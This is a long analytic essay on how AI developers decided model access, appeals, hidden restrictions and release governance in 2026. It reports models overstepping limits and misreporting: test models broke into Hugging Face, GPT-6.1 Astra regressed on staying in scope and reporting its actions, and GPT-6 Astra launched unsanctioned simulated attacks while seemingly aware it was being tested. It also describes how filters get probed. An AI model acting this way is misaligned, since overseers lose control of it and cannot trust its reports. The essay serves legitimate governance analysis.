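Companies can reasonably object that publishing their criteria can help impostors prepare, and that explaining a rejection can help them do better next time.

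The reply is weakest as an argument against publishing what evidence applicants must supply. Knowing that Anthropic accepts a credit for finding a flaw does not help a criminal who has never found one. Anthropic asks for links to sources that it can check independently, such as a public registry, and this evidence is hard to fake even when everyone knows it is required. It says that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

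Anthropic's route for smaller testing firms is easier to abuse. A foreign intelligence service could meet the published requirements by registering a company, waiting a year, hiring two certified testers and having them write a report. Publishing the requirements saves it some guesswork, but a service that patient could also learn them by sending in a few applications, so keeping them secret would mostly hold up honest small firms. To guard against such an applicant, a developer has to rely more on monitoring what the firm does once it has access.

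OpenAI has better grounds for keeping its fraud detection methods secret, but it can still give most applicants a useful reason, such as an unreadable photograph, an unsupported region or an account that is too new. When it rejects someone for suspected fraud, it could say only that the application failed a security check and let a second reviewer look at the evidence in private.

Appeals matter because even a fairly good check can refuse mostly honest people. Suppose 10 of 1,000 applicants are attackers, and the check stops 8 of them but also refuses 3% of the honest applicants, or about 30 people. Nearly four in five of the people refused are then honest. Now suppose appeals let in 25 of those honest people and one more attacker. That might be a good trade for Daybreak Blue, which hardly helped with advanced attacks in August, but a terrible one for a model that can break into power grids.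 The danger of being fooled is therefore a reason to make appeals stricter at higher tiers, but a poor reason to have none at the lowest.

The companies do not depend on identity checks alone. OpenAI states in *Request Daybreak Access* that it does not expect its application measures to prevent all misuse and that they work alongside other safeguards. The researcher Helton, in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares Anthropic's programme to the "know your customer" rules for banks, which must establish who a customer is before opening an account. Banks tell customers which documents to bring but disclose much less about what makes a transaction look suspicious. AI developers could similarly tell applicants what to submit but disclose much less about what makes a user's activity look suspicious.

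### Is every criterion political?

Some critics argue that Project Glasswing exposed a gap in governance that better paperwork would not close, because any criterion for deciding who gets such a powerful model involves political judgements that no company has the standing to make.

Their argument starts with an ambitious criterion, whether access decisions would strengthen democracy. A developer using it would have to decide which states are democratic enough to get the model early, and what to do when two factions both claim to be a country's government. It would also need a policy for an ally that is sliding into authoritarian rule. If it supplied a small democracy, a powerful autocracy might demand the same treatment and threaten that democracy.

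The critics argue that even if a developer chose the more modest aim of serving "credible defenders" first, people would disagree about who those are. An American company may think first of the firms that run infrastructure for American consumers, while a citizen of a middle-sized country may consider her own government's cybersecurity agency the most credible defender. The critics conclude that a body with democratic authority should set the criteria, and that the companies should answer to it.

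This is persuasive about the general phrase "credible defenders", but much less so about what reviewers spend most of their time checking. It is not a political question whether an applicant is the person in the passport, whether a firm uses secure logins or whether its staff have ever found a real flaw. When a scheme has room for everyone who passes, as the automated part of Daybreak more or less does, technical criteria can settle most cases.

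The choice of evidence can still make access decisions political. The accreditations that Anthropic names as examples include CHECK, a British government scheme, and FedRAMP, an American one. A good testing firm in Jakarta may have neither. The Estonian resident may have failed the identity check because of a bad camera or because the system handles his type of document poorly. In the second case, a technical limitation would be excluding a whole class of non-citizens. Companies can correct such problems without a theory of democracy by accepting other evidence, as Anthropic does for smaller firms.

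The grounds that Anthropic published in October are much better evidence for the critics. Some were technical, such as whether it could confirm an organisation's identity, and requirements rose with the tier. But Anthropic also considered an applicant's legal and regulatory environment, including the risk that the applicant could be compelled to hand over access. Most governments, including the American government, can compel companies, so Anthropic has to judge which ones are likely to abuse that power. It also took "a more cautious approach" to organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Many people would welcome that, but others would say that in a democracy, police and intelligence agencies have a better mandate than any software company.

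These judgements may be sensible, and a developer that ignored them could end up supplying its models to a secret police force. Anthropic still has to make them with the list gone from the page, but it is now harder to see how it does so, which is a good reason to put the list back.

The critics go too far if they mean that every access decision must be made outside the company. A version of their objection also applies to a regulator in Washington, which would have at least as much reason as Anthropic to put American infrastructure first. But a regulator is an authority that voters have some way of changing. The critics' argument is therefore strongest for decisions that depend on the character of a government or on whose safety comes first, and those are concentrated in the upper tiers. A developer could approve ordinary defenders on technical grounds and seek outside authority for the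 rest.

### Writing the procedure down first

One remedy is for developers to commit to their criteria before applications arrive. Kembery and Reed, whose grid of users and access styles predates all of these programmes, want each company to publish a Responsible Access Policy. The company would test what a model can do under each style of access, assess the aims, skills and resources of each group of users, and state in advance what evidence would lead it to grant or withdraw access. It would also record the conditions under which it would change each major decision.

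They want definitions precise enough for an outside watchdog to notice when a company departs from them. "The applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem" would be too vague, because almost any decision is compatible with it. A written rule on withdrawal might also have helped the people who lost access to Daybreak Blue in August. OpenAI could have promised that a person would review the case of anyone it removed by mistake before treating them as ineligible. It might still have refused some of them, because it may have approved them by mistake in the first place.

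However, the proposal is mainly about groups and contains little about people whom a company puts in the wrong one. Kembery and Reed also warned that a badly executed policy, one that looks impressive but changes nothing, could weaken the demand for legislation.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes taking the design of tiers away from developers. It sorts AI systems into three tiers. AI for Learning should be open to nearly everyone. AI for Exploration is for researchers and businesses, with stricter registration and monitoring for more capable systems. Full-Scale Frontier AI is for vetted organisations and purposes. Each system is assessed on its capability, its autonomy, the harm that errors could do in its field, and its declared use and safety record, and it goes into the highest tier that any of these four measures indicates. If the developer of Heron, the invented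 flaw-finding model, offered it as a teaching aid, Heron would still go into the frontier tier because it can break into important software.

The proposal recommends that independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, set the tiers, and that an international standards body publish common criteria. That would give the rules a better mandate than a developer could alone. But the scheme is far more precise about models, whose autonomy it rates on a five-step scale, than about applicants to the frontier tier, for whom it relies on broad terms such as legitimate need and organisational responsibility. A hospital and a spyware company would apply to the same tier, and somebody would still have to tell them apart. The freelance researcher would probably be no better off than under Daybreak Red, since the tier is for organisations.

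### What an appeals body could do

The best-known appeals body at a technology company is the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. It began taking cases in 2020. Its members come from outside the company, and Meta pays for it through a trust. Meta must carry out the Board's ruling on a post unless that would break the law, but it can decline the Board's recommendations on policy.

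The Board has shown that outsiders can make a company state its rules. In May 2021 it upheld Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump after the attack on the US Capitol, but objected to making it indefinite, a penalty that did not appear in the company's rules. Facebook then set a term of two years and published a scale of penalties for similar cases. An AI developer that refuses people on unpublished grounds would benefit from similar outside review.

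A body like the Board can directly help only a few of the people who appeal to it. In 2021 users sent the Board more than a million appeals, and it decided 20 cases, overturning Meta in 14. Those 20 were not a random sample, so they don't show that Meta was wrong 70% of the time. The Board also depended on Meta for information, and in October 2021 it complained that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming about cross-check, a system that gave prominent users extra review before the company removed their posts. At first, users could appeal to the Board about a post but not about losing an account, which is more like losing access to a model.

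Daybreak's failed verifications would overwhelm a board of this kind, and most need only a review by a staff member who did not make the original decision, can see the records and has the power to correct a mistake. An outside panel would be more useful for disputes about the criteria, such as whether serving a police force should count against a security firm. The panel would need to see the confidential evidence. It should also be able to choose refusals to examine without waiting for an appeal, because people who don't know why they failed cannot argue an appeal well.

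Delay would also be a problem. The Oversight Board allows itself up to 90 days for a standard case. Anthropic replaced Mythos 5.1 with Mythos 5.2 in about two months, so a security firm that won its appeal on that timetable could gain the right to use a model that had already been replaced, unless the ruling also applied to the next one.

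## Hidden restrictions and rules that favour the company that makes them

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a restriction that users could not detect, whereas people who fail OpenAI's identity check know that they have failed. The restriction applied to work on frontier language models, which is Anthropic's own business. Critics objected that it was secret and that it served Anthropic's interests. These objections need separate answers, because a company can hide a rule that brings it no advantage or announce one that only holds back its competitors.

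### What Anthropic disclosed, and where

In its launch post, Anthropic promised to tell users whenever its filters diverted a request to Opus 4.8. The post listed three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training one model on another's answers). *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), an essay published the next day, pointed out that the post left out a fourth area.

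On page 13 of a 319-page system card, Anthropic disclosed that it would make Fable 5 less effective on requests aimed at developing frontier language models, such as building systems that spread training across many machines. It might do so by altering the request, steering the model's internal activity or making small changes to its parameters. The user would still get an answer from Fable 5, but it would be worse, and the change would "not be visible to the user". The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced the passage in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*.

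Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It could have mattered a great deal to those organisations. If they accounted for all the affected traffic and used Fable 5 as much as the average customer, the restriction would have weakened responses to about 30% of their requests (0.03 divided by 0.1). If they used it ten times as much, it would have weakened responses to about 3%.

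### The objections and the reversal

Within hours, the passage had angered people who rarely agree with each other. Goldman (2026) collected their reactions for Fortune in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that companies had exaggerated AI's dangers to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard objected that Anthropic still let itself use its top model for frontier research, so the technology would advance anyway and the imbalance of power would grow.

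Lambert objected mainly to the secrecy. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he wrote that a model that becomes less intelligent without telling him is "categorically misaligned AI". Howard's complaint would have applied equally to a disclosed restriction, and so would Will Brown's. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* quotes Brown, who is from the open-source start-up Prime Intellect and felt Anthropic was telling the public that it trusted nobody else to do AI research.

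Some critics exaggerated the rule's scope. Behnam Neyshabur, who once co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, joked that Fable would turn stupid when someone working on Alzheimer's disease reached the AI part of the project. Anthropic's stated target was much narrower, but it had made such fears hard to disprove because users could not check what the rule restricted in practice.

Anthropic backed down late on 10 June, the day after the launch, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. It apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and recorded the change in its revised *System Card* (2026). In its apps, requests that trigger the classifier now go to Opus 4.8, and users see a notice. API customers get a refusal with a reason, unless they have chosen to switch to another model automatically.

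### Anthropic's case for hiding the limit

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes in full Anthropic's explanation for hiding the limit, which was that people can probe a visible safeguard. An attacker can send thousands of versions of a request, see which ones the filter catches and keep adjusting the rest. The UK's AI Security Institute has published a method that automates this. Visible filters therefore have to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic said it could aim an invisible limit more narrowly, release the model quickly and catch very few innocent requests.

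The change involved a trade-off and made things worse for some users. Anthropic warned that they might see more false positives. One reader of the *Thoughts* essay reported being moved to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. He said the answer was so good that he wouldn't have noticed the switch without the message.

The essay raises an awkward question for this defence. If hidden limits are harder to evade, why didn't Anthropic use them against hacking, where the danger is clearer? One good answer is that a hospital might ask Fable to check its software, get a deliberately weak review and conclude that the software was safe. An honest security team is better off with a refusal than with false reassurance. But an honest AI researcher could be misled in the same way and drop a sound training method because Fable had implemented it badly.

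Outsiders also had no way to check that false positives were rare. Users who run into a visible filter complain, and their complaints help the company correct it. Under the hidden limit, innocent users would not have known there was anything to report. The filter could also have widened over time, and users would have noticed only that the model seemed to be getting worse.

### Is a notice in a long document enough?

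Anthropic published the rule, a reason for it, the methods and an estimate of its reach. A company determined to deceive its customers would have published none of this, and critics found the passage within hours. The disclosure therefore partly meets the test of publicity. But the launch post undermined it by listing other restrictions and promising to inform users, so readers would reasonably have assumed that there were no hidden restrictions.

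The test also covers the reasons for individual refusals, which no general notice could provide. A government may hide its speed cameras if it tells drivers that hidden cameras exist, because a driver who is caught gets a letter giving the time and place and can contest the fine. Fable's users would never have received an individual notice like this, so they could not have appealed, and nobody outside Anthropic could have checked whether it treated similar users alike.

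The general notice also burdened people whose work might never have triggered the limit. The *Thoughts* essay describes conversations between its author and many friends who did safety research. Almost none of them could tell whether their work would trigger the limit, so they were reluctant to use Fable at all. A more prominent notice would have made more people unsure without helping any of them find out whether the limit applied to them.

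Keeping a decision secret from the person it affects can be acceptable if someone else can review it. Banks in many countries must report suspicious transactions without telling the customer, but the report goes to a public authority. Anthropic's notice mentioned no outside body that would examine the hidden limits, so the policy failed the test of publicity even though Anthropic had announced it.

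### What the reversal left in place

Lambert wrote in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers* that he could now test Fable in his own work and know whether it was restricting him. He had expected Anthropic to limit AI research eventually, and said he lost more trust over the secrecy than he would have over an open restriction. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category of refusals. Anthropic kept it, so outside researchers get a weaker model for AI research while Anthropic's staff use the full one.

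Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the secrecy a serious mistake but thought Anthropic had "fully legitimate reasons" to keep others from building frontier models with Fable, even if some of those reasons were competitive. That view is reasonable by ordinary business standards, since nobody expects a carmaker to lend its design software to another carmaker. But Anthropic gave a safety reason, and so it asks more of the researchers it excludes. It asks them to accept a loss to make everyone safer, and they have no reason to do so on those grounds if the real aim is to protect Anthropic's lead.

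Anthropic's stated reason was that it worried about speeding up AI development in general, and in particular about helping developers who might not have "commensurate safeguards". The general worry applies to Anthropic's own research at least as much as to anyone else's. The worry about safeguards could justify an exception for Anthropic, but it gives no reason to restrict an equally careful developer.

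The evidence of danger was also weaker here than for hacking. Anthropic had watched an earlier model break into operating systems, but it offered no comparable evidence for this risk and said it was uncertain how severe the risk was. In the same system card, it reported that the model did not seem close to replacing Anthropic's researchers and that AI had not yet doubled the company's pace of progress for a sustained period. A smaller speedup could still be harmful if it went to a careless rival.

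### Telling a safety reason from a commercial one

Outsiders can't read a company's motives, but they can ask whether it applies its stated reason when doing so is inconvenient. Suppose the developer of Heron refuses to supply other AI companies because hackers could steal the model from their networks. Three questions help to test this reason:

1. **Would the developer apply the rule to itself?** If its own network is just as exposed, it should also stop keeping Heron there.
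2. **Would it apply the rule to a partner?** If it supplies an investor with an equally weak network, the stated reason doesn't explain who gets access.
3. **Would it apply the rule to a rival with equal safeguards?** If a competitor passes the same security audit as the developer and still gets a refusal, the developer needs some other reason.

The answers are evidence but can't settle the matter alone. A company may have good reason to trust its own staff more than strangers, and a partner may have accepted inspections that a rival refused. Motives are also often mixed, and a rule that helps the company can still be a good safety rule if the company would have adopted it for safety reasons alone.

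Fable's limit does badly on the first question with respect to the general pace of AI, because Anthropic still uses its best model for its own research. There is too little public information to answer the question about partners. On the third, the limit treats careful and reckless rivals the same, because Anthropic designed the classifiers to detect what a request is about and has described no exemption for developers with good safeguards.

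An exemption for vetted researchers would fit Anthropic's stated reason better. Lambert proposed one for academics and non-profit researchers, and Anthropic was already planning something similar for biologists. Vetting rivals would be harder because they would have to show their security arrangements to a competitor. An independent assessor could vet them instead, and a developer that refused even that would struggle to defend its rule as a safety measure.

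### Bans on building competing models

Anthropic's classifiers enforced an existing rule. The company's consumer terms forbid customers to use its services to develop "any products or services that compete with our Services", including by training AI models. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* notes that AI labs, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, often bar one another from using their models.

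The best case for these bans is that they help prevent distillation, in which a rival buys a large number of a model's answers and trains a cheaper model on them. This is a relevant commercial reason for a ban, since a developer may spend billions on a model and would have less incentive to invest if anyone could copy the result. There may also be a safety reason, because the copy could have the original's dangerous capabilities without its safeguards. But a ban for that purpose could exempt developers whose safeguards were good enough.

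Anthropic's clause covers much more than distillation. Read literally, it would stop a start-up from using Claude to write a coding assistant that competed with Anthropic's own, even if the start-up trained no model. It is hard to see what danger that would prevent. The clause would also cover a rival with better safeguards than Anthropic's, so it can only be justified as a commercial rule. Such a rule may be lawful and ordinary, but a customer does not endanger anyone just by breaking it. If every leading developer has a similar ban, a newcomer can't avoid the restriction by switching suppliers.

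Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, did not follow the rule it set for others. OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI broke OpenAI's terms, which OpenAI described as similar to xAI's. According to the research firm IDC (2026), xAI had trained its Grok model on OpenAI's outputs.

### Cutting off rivals

Developers have also withdrawn access from particular companies:

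| Date | Decision | Reason reported | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Anthropic cuts off most of Windsurf's direct supply | OpenAI was reportedly buying Windsurf | Less than five days |
| Summer 2025 | Anthropic cuts off OpenAI | Benchmarking | Unclear |
| January 2026 | Anthropic cuts off xAI | A policy on major competitors, according to an xAI co-founder | Apparently none |
| August 2026 | OpenAI plans to cut off Cursor | Past breaches of contract by Musk's companies | 76 days |

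Windsurf is a coding tool that lets programmers use models from several developers. DevX's *Anthropic cuts Windsurf’s access to Claude* quotes the Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, who said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Kaplan at least presented the decision to cut access as commercial. The short notice Anthropic gave is harder to defend, because the programmers who relied on Claude through Windsurf were not Anthropic's rivals and had done nothing wrong.

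There is less evidence about OpenAI's own loss of access. The website The State of AI attributes it to benchmarking (tests that compare models' performance). If that was the only reason, it was a poor one, because competitors' tests are among the few outside checks on a developer's claims.

xAI's engineers found in January that they could no longer reach Claude through Cursor. Storyboard18's *Anthropic blocks xAI from using Claude, deepening rivalry in the AI race* quotes an email in which the co-founder Tony Wu told staff to expect "a hit on productivity". Musk's rocket company SpaceX acquired xAI early in the year. In May, as Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) reported, Anthropic agreed to use all the capacity of a SpaceX data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia processors.

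SpaceX then bought Cursor in August. On 28 August OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor, and within hours Anthropic promised more computing power for Claude there, according to Reuters' *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor* (2026). Anthropic had cut off Windsurf when a rival was about to buy it, but increased its support for Cursor after a rival bought it. The obvious difference is that SpaceX had become Anthropic's partner. IDC also saw Anthropic's decision as deepening an alliance with SpaceX that rested partly on computing power.

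This shows that Anthropic's treatment of rivals can change with its business interests, which gives outsiders a reason to scrutinise the safety reason it gave for Fable's limit. It doesn't prove that Anthropic dropped a safety rule to favour another company. Anthropic had not presented the earlier cut-offs as safety measures, and serving Cursor's customers is different from helping xAI's engineers build Grok.

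OpenAI said it was leaving Cursor because it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms, as Musk's companies had broken contracts before. A rival can address that concern by accepting monitoring or offering other assurances about how it will behave, but it cannot address Kaplan's reason, which was the rivalry itself. OpenAI also gave the longest notice its contract allowed, and programmers could have kept using its models in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly.

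The cut-off never took effect. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026), published by The Next Web, reported that OpenAI extended the November deadline and then reached a new agreement with SpaceX on 2 December. OpenAI said the agreement, which covers the tool under its new name, Grok Build, included stronger protections on the use of its models and their outputs. OpenAI may have reversed its decision because those protections dealt with the risk of another breach, the reason it had originally given for the cut-off. It may also have wanted to keep a large customer. OpenAI could make the first explanation more credible by publishing the protections and offering the same terms to other rivals.

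## Who inside the company decides on release

OpenAI's dispute over Cursor was about a contract, but a developer decides whether a new model is safe enough to release through a separate procedure, set out in its safety framework. A company that makes this choice on everyone's behalf can defend the decision better if someone other than the person who wants the launch has the power to stop it.

OpenAI has published most of the steps in its procedure for deciding on release, and it had to use them repeatedly in 2026. The steps come from the second version of its *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, which OpenAI was still applying in September 2026.

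### How Heron would go through OpenAI's rules

Suppose OpenAI had trained Heron, the invented flaw-finding model. OpenAI's framework covers three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to speed up AI research. It deals only with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

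Staff first run automated tests on a version of Heron that almost never refuses, to find out what a skilled attacker could get out of it. OpenAI decides in advance which scores suggest that a model may have reached its High or Critical threshold. In cybersecurity, a High model could, for example, automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A Critical model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it deploys a High model. For a Critical model, it also needs them during development.

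Staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can conclude that Heron has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for a deeper study, perhaps by outside experts. If Heron has crossed one, the group receives a second report on the ways Heron could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that those safeguards work, and the remaining risk. OpenAI counts "trust-based access" as a safeguard, so the group might find the risk acceptable because only vetted security firms would get Heron.

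The group then recommends a launch, asks for more evidence or proposes stricter conditions. Its recommendation goes to OpenAI's leadership, which the framework defines as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. That person decides whether to launch and how much of the remaining risk to accept. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand information, and the board can reverse it.

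### Advice that the chief executive can ignore

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has no veto. The company's leadership appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms, and can make decisions without the group.

A reasonable case for this arrangement is that when one person decides, everyone knows who is responsible, and a nervous committee can't block a launch forever by never finishing its review. But a member who advises against a launch depends for reappointment on the person who may have wanted it, which gives members some reason to be agreeable. There's no public sign that OpenAI has dropped anyone for advising against a launch.

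OpenAI's record-keeping limits the problem a little. The company promises to document the group's reasoning, and employees can request a summary of the test results and the recommendation. A chief executive who overruled the group would therefore have trouble hiding it from the staff. Hiding it from the public would be easier, because OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for major launches but not the group's advice.

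A review also fails if a model never reaches the reviewers. In testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, described in *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), former chief technology officer Mira Murati said that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had once wrongly told her that the lawyers had cleared a model to bypass an internal safety board. She said she did not believe he was telling the truth. This is one former executive's account, and Murati left in 2024, before the current framework. Under that framework, the advisory group decides in doubtful cases whether a model needs review, which would help in a similar situation if leadership let the group do its job.

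The group also depends on the people who run the tests. In August, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks and divided its work among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team but confirmed that it had separate research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Specialists may well know their own subjects better, but the combined risk from a model that is fairly good at both hacking and AI research could go unnoticed unless Jain or the advisory group considers the two skills together.

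### A committee that can stop a launch

The Safety and Security Committee is a stronger check because its powers don't rest only on OpenAI's own rules. In October 2025 OpenAI completed a restructuring that turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and left a nonprofit in control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this in return for 20 concessions. The most important, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, is that directors deciding on safety and security may consider only OpenAI's mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. The committee, which is part of the nonprofit's board, can require changes to a release or halt it.

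The committee has apparently used its authority. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in the Musk case that it had twice "formally requested a delay" of a model. He added that its requests for more information had delayed models many other times, and that the committee had met no pushback.

Kolter's testimony is the best public evidence that the committee matters, but it leaves out when the committee acted, on which models, and why. His description would fit a three-day delay over a missing test or a three-month delay over a dangerous model. The lack of pushback is also hard to interpret. Management may respect the committee, or the committee may never have asked for anything management badly wanted to refuse.

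The committee's independence is open to doubt. As of September 2026, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the board of the commercial company, so most of the directors who could object to a launch also oversaw the business that would profit from it. The restructuring agreements gave OpenAI a year to find a second director who would serve only the nonprofit. After ten months, it had not named one, but it had appointed two directors to both boards, each of whom runs a company that is a notable OpenAI customer.

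Not For Private Gain also found no public evidence that the nonprofit has dedicated staff to help it oversee the company. Unless it has staff that OpenAI hasn't mentioned, the committee's members, all part-time, have to judge a launch mainly from reports by the managers they are supposed to check. OpenAI also hasn't explained what counts as a "safety and security" decision, so it's unclear whether the committee could object to, say, a military contract or OpenAI's own engineers using an untested model.

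An incident in July 2026 showed how much this could matter. OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to one of the tests but advised that stopping it "was not required". After a server crash on 4 July, OpenAI made a repair and resumed the tests three days later. The committee is overseeing the investigation, but its part-time directors could have intervened earlier only if someone had told them about the warnings, and the public doesn't know whether anyone did.

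### The two Astra decisions

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. It had never placed a model at that level. OpenAI's framework called for it to halt further development of such a model until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard. The company had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but had not done so.

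OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet a new set of security controls and let the rest continue. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reported a two-week pause in some training. The company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 1 September, 25 days after the first warning, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release.

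OpenAI can argue that it followed its framework, because it specified controls and allowed only the work that met them. Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI was improvising the standard at the moment it needed one. The precautions did take a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much as the activity it monitored. But OpenAI itself found the danger, wrote the standard and judged that it had met it, all within a month, and it cited no outside approval for any of these steps.

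Later in September, OpenAI cancelled the launch of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had confirmed the decision. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and one of whether it reported what it had done.

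The decision was costly. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, noted that the news came a day before OpenAI's developer event and that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic. The decision is therefore good evidence that OpenAI's managers will sometimes put safety ahead of a launch, but much weaker evidence that anyone can make them do so. Jain explained it publicly, and nothing in the reports suggests that the board's committee forced it. Stronger evidence would be a case in which the committee stopped a release that leadership wanted. Kolter's two delays may have been such cases, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell.

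Outsiders also don't know exactly what standard OpenAI applied. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already argued that the document's sections on safeguards generally don't specify a required level of assurance, so it "isn't much of a commitment". GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than GPT-6 Astra, but GPT-6 Astra may be a poor basis for comparison. OpenAI had called it "our most aligned model to date", but Jackson pointed to a report by the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that it carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The model often appeared to know that it was in a simulation, so the finding may not apply to real use.

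Jackson gave OpenAI credit for the decision but thought it "negligent and naive" to rely on any private company to make it. Even if OpenAI behaves well, he argued, its competitors have every reason to exploit the delay. Companies can also disagree about whether to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced its August pause days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough to carry on. Anthropic may have been right about its own systems, but each company was judging itself, and the public had no common standard for comparing them.

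### OpenAI's second framework

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties under California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice. At the launch, OpenAI described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The two differ in several ways:

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
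|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
| Main risks | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, loss of control |
| Internal use | Covers major internal systems, and Critical models during development | Mostly covers external deployment, with some internal risks |
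| Most dangerous models | Halt development until a Critical standard exists | No such halt, but OpenAI must find the remaining risk acceptable before deployment |
| Outside experts | OpenAI will involve them if it thinks a launch warrants it and they are available | OpenAI "may" involve them |
| Changes | Leadership decides after the advisory group's recommendation | The legal department runs the process, the board committee sees material changes, and OpenAI publishes them with reasons within 30 days |

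Not For Private Gain calls the newer framework a watered-down version of the older one, but that is only partly fair. The newer framework covers much smaller disasters, adds risks such as manipulation, and has a better procedure for changes. The two also differ less on outside experts than critics suggest, because OpenAI's earlier promise to use them had so many conditions.

The critics' stronger argument is that OpenAI made one of its most demanding commitments, the promise to halt development of a Critical model, only in its Preparedness Framework, which is harder to enforce. California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI adopted to comply with SB 53, but that document doesn't contain the promise. OpenAI may still fully intend to keep the promise.

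### If a rival releases a dangerous model first

The Preparedness Framework also lets OpenAI lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

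Such a clause makes sense because a developer that ignored its rivals' releases, such as GLM-5.3, would keep restrictions long after they had stopped working.

But the conditions are weaker than they look. Users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, so almost any safeguards OpenAI kept would be more protective. The condition about overall risk is more demanding, but several companies can each meet it and together still add a meaningful amount of risk. Suppose five developers lower their safeguards in turn, and each correctly finds that its step raises the total risk by only 2%, which seems too little to matter. Together they have raised it by about 10%, and a sixth developer would measure its own step against the new, higher level.

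OpenAI makes all of these findings itself, although it promises to share information supporting the claim that its safeguards remain stronger. It justified releasing GPT-6 Astra by arguing that it had added enough safeguards. It did not rely on the clause, which would let it avoid making that argument.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, compared companies' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found that the policies share features such as oversight, conditions for halting development and procedures for updating them. The policies differ in who makes the final decision on release.

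Under the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force in 2025, the chief executive and a designated officer decided whether a model's safeguards were sufficient, and informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The board approved changes to the policy after consulting the Trust. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival had already passed the same danger threshold without such safeguards, much as OpenAI can.

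OpenAI has no equivalent of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect a majority of its directors. Those directors can replace the chief executive, so ultimate control over management can rest with people whom investors did not choose. However, the trustees do not vote on whether to launch a model, and a large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust without the trustees' consent.

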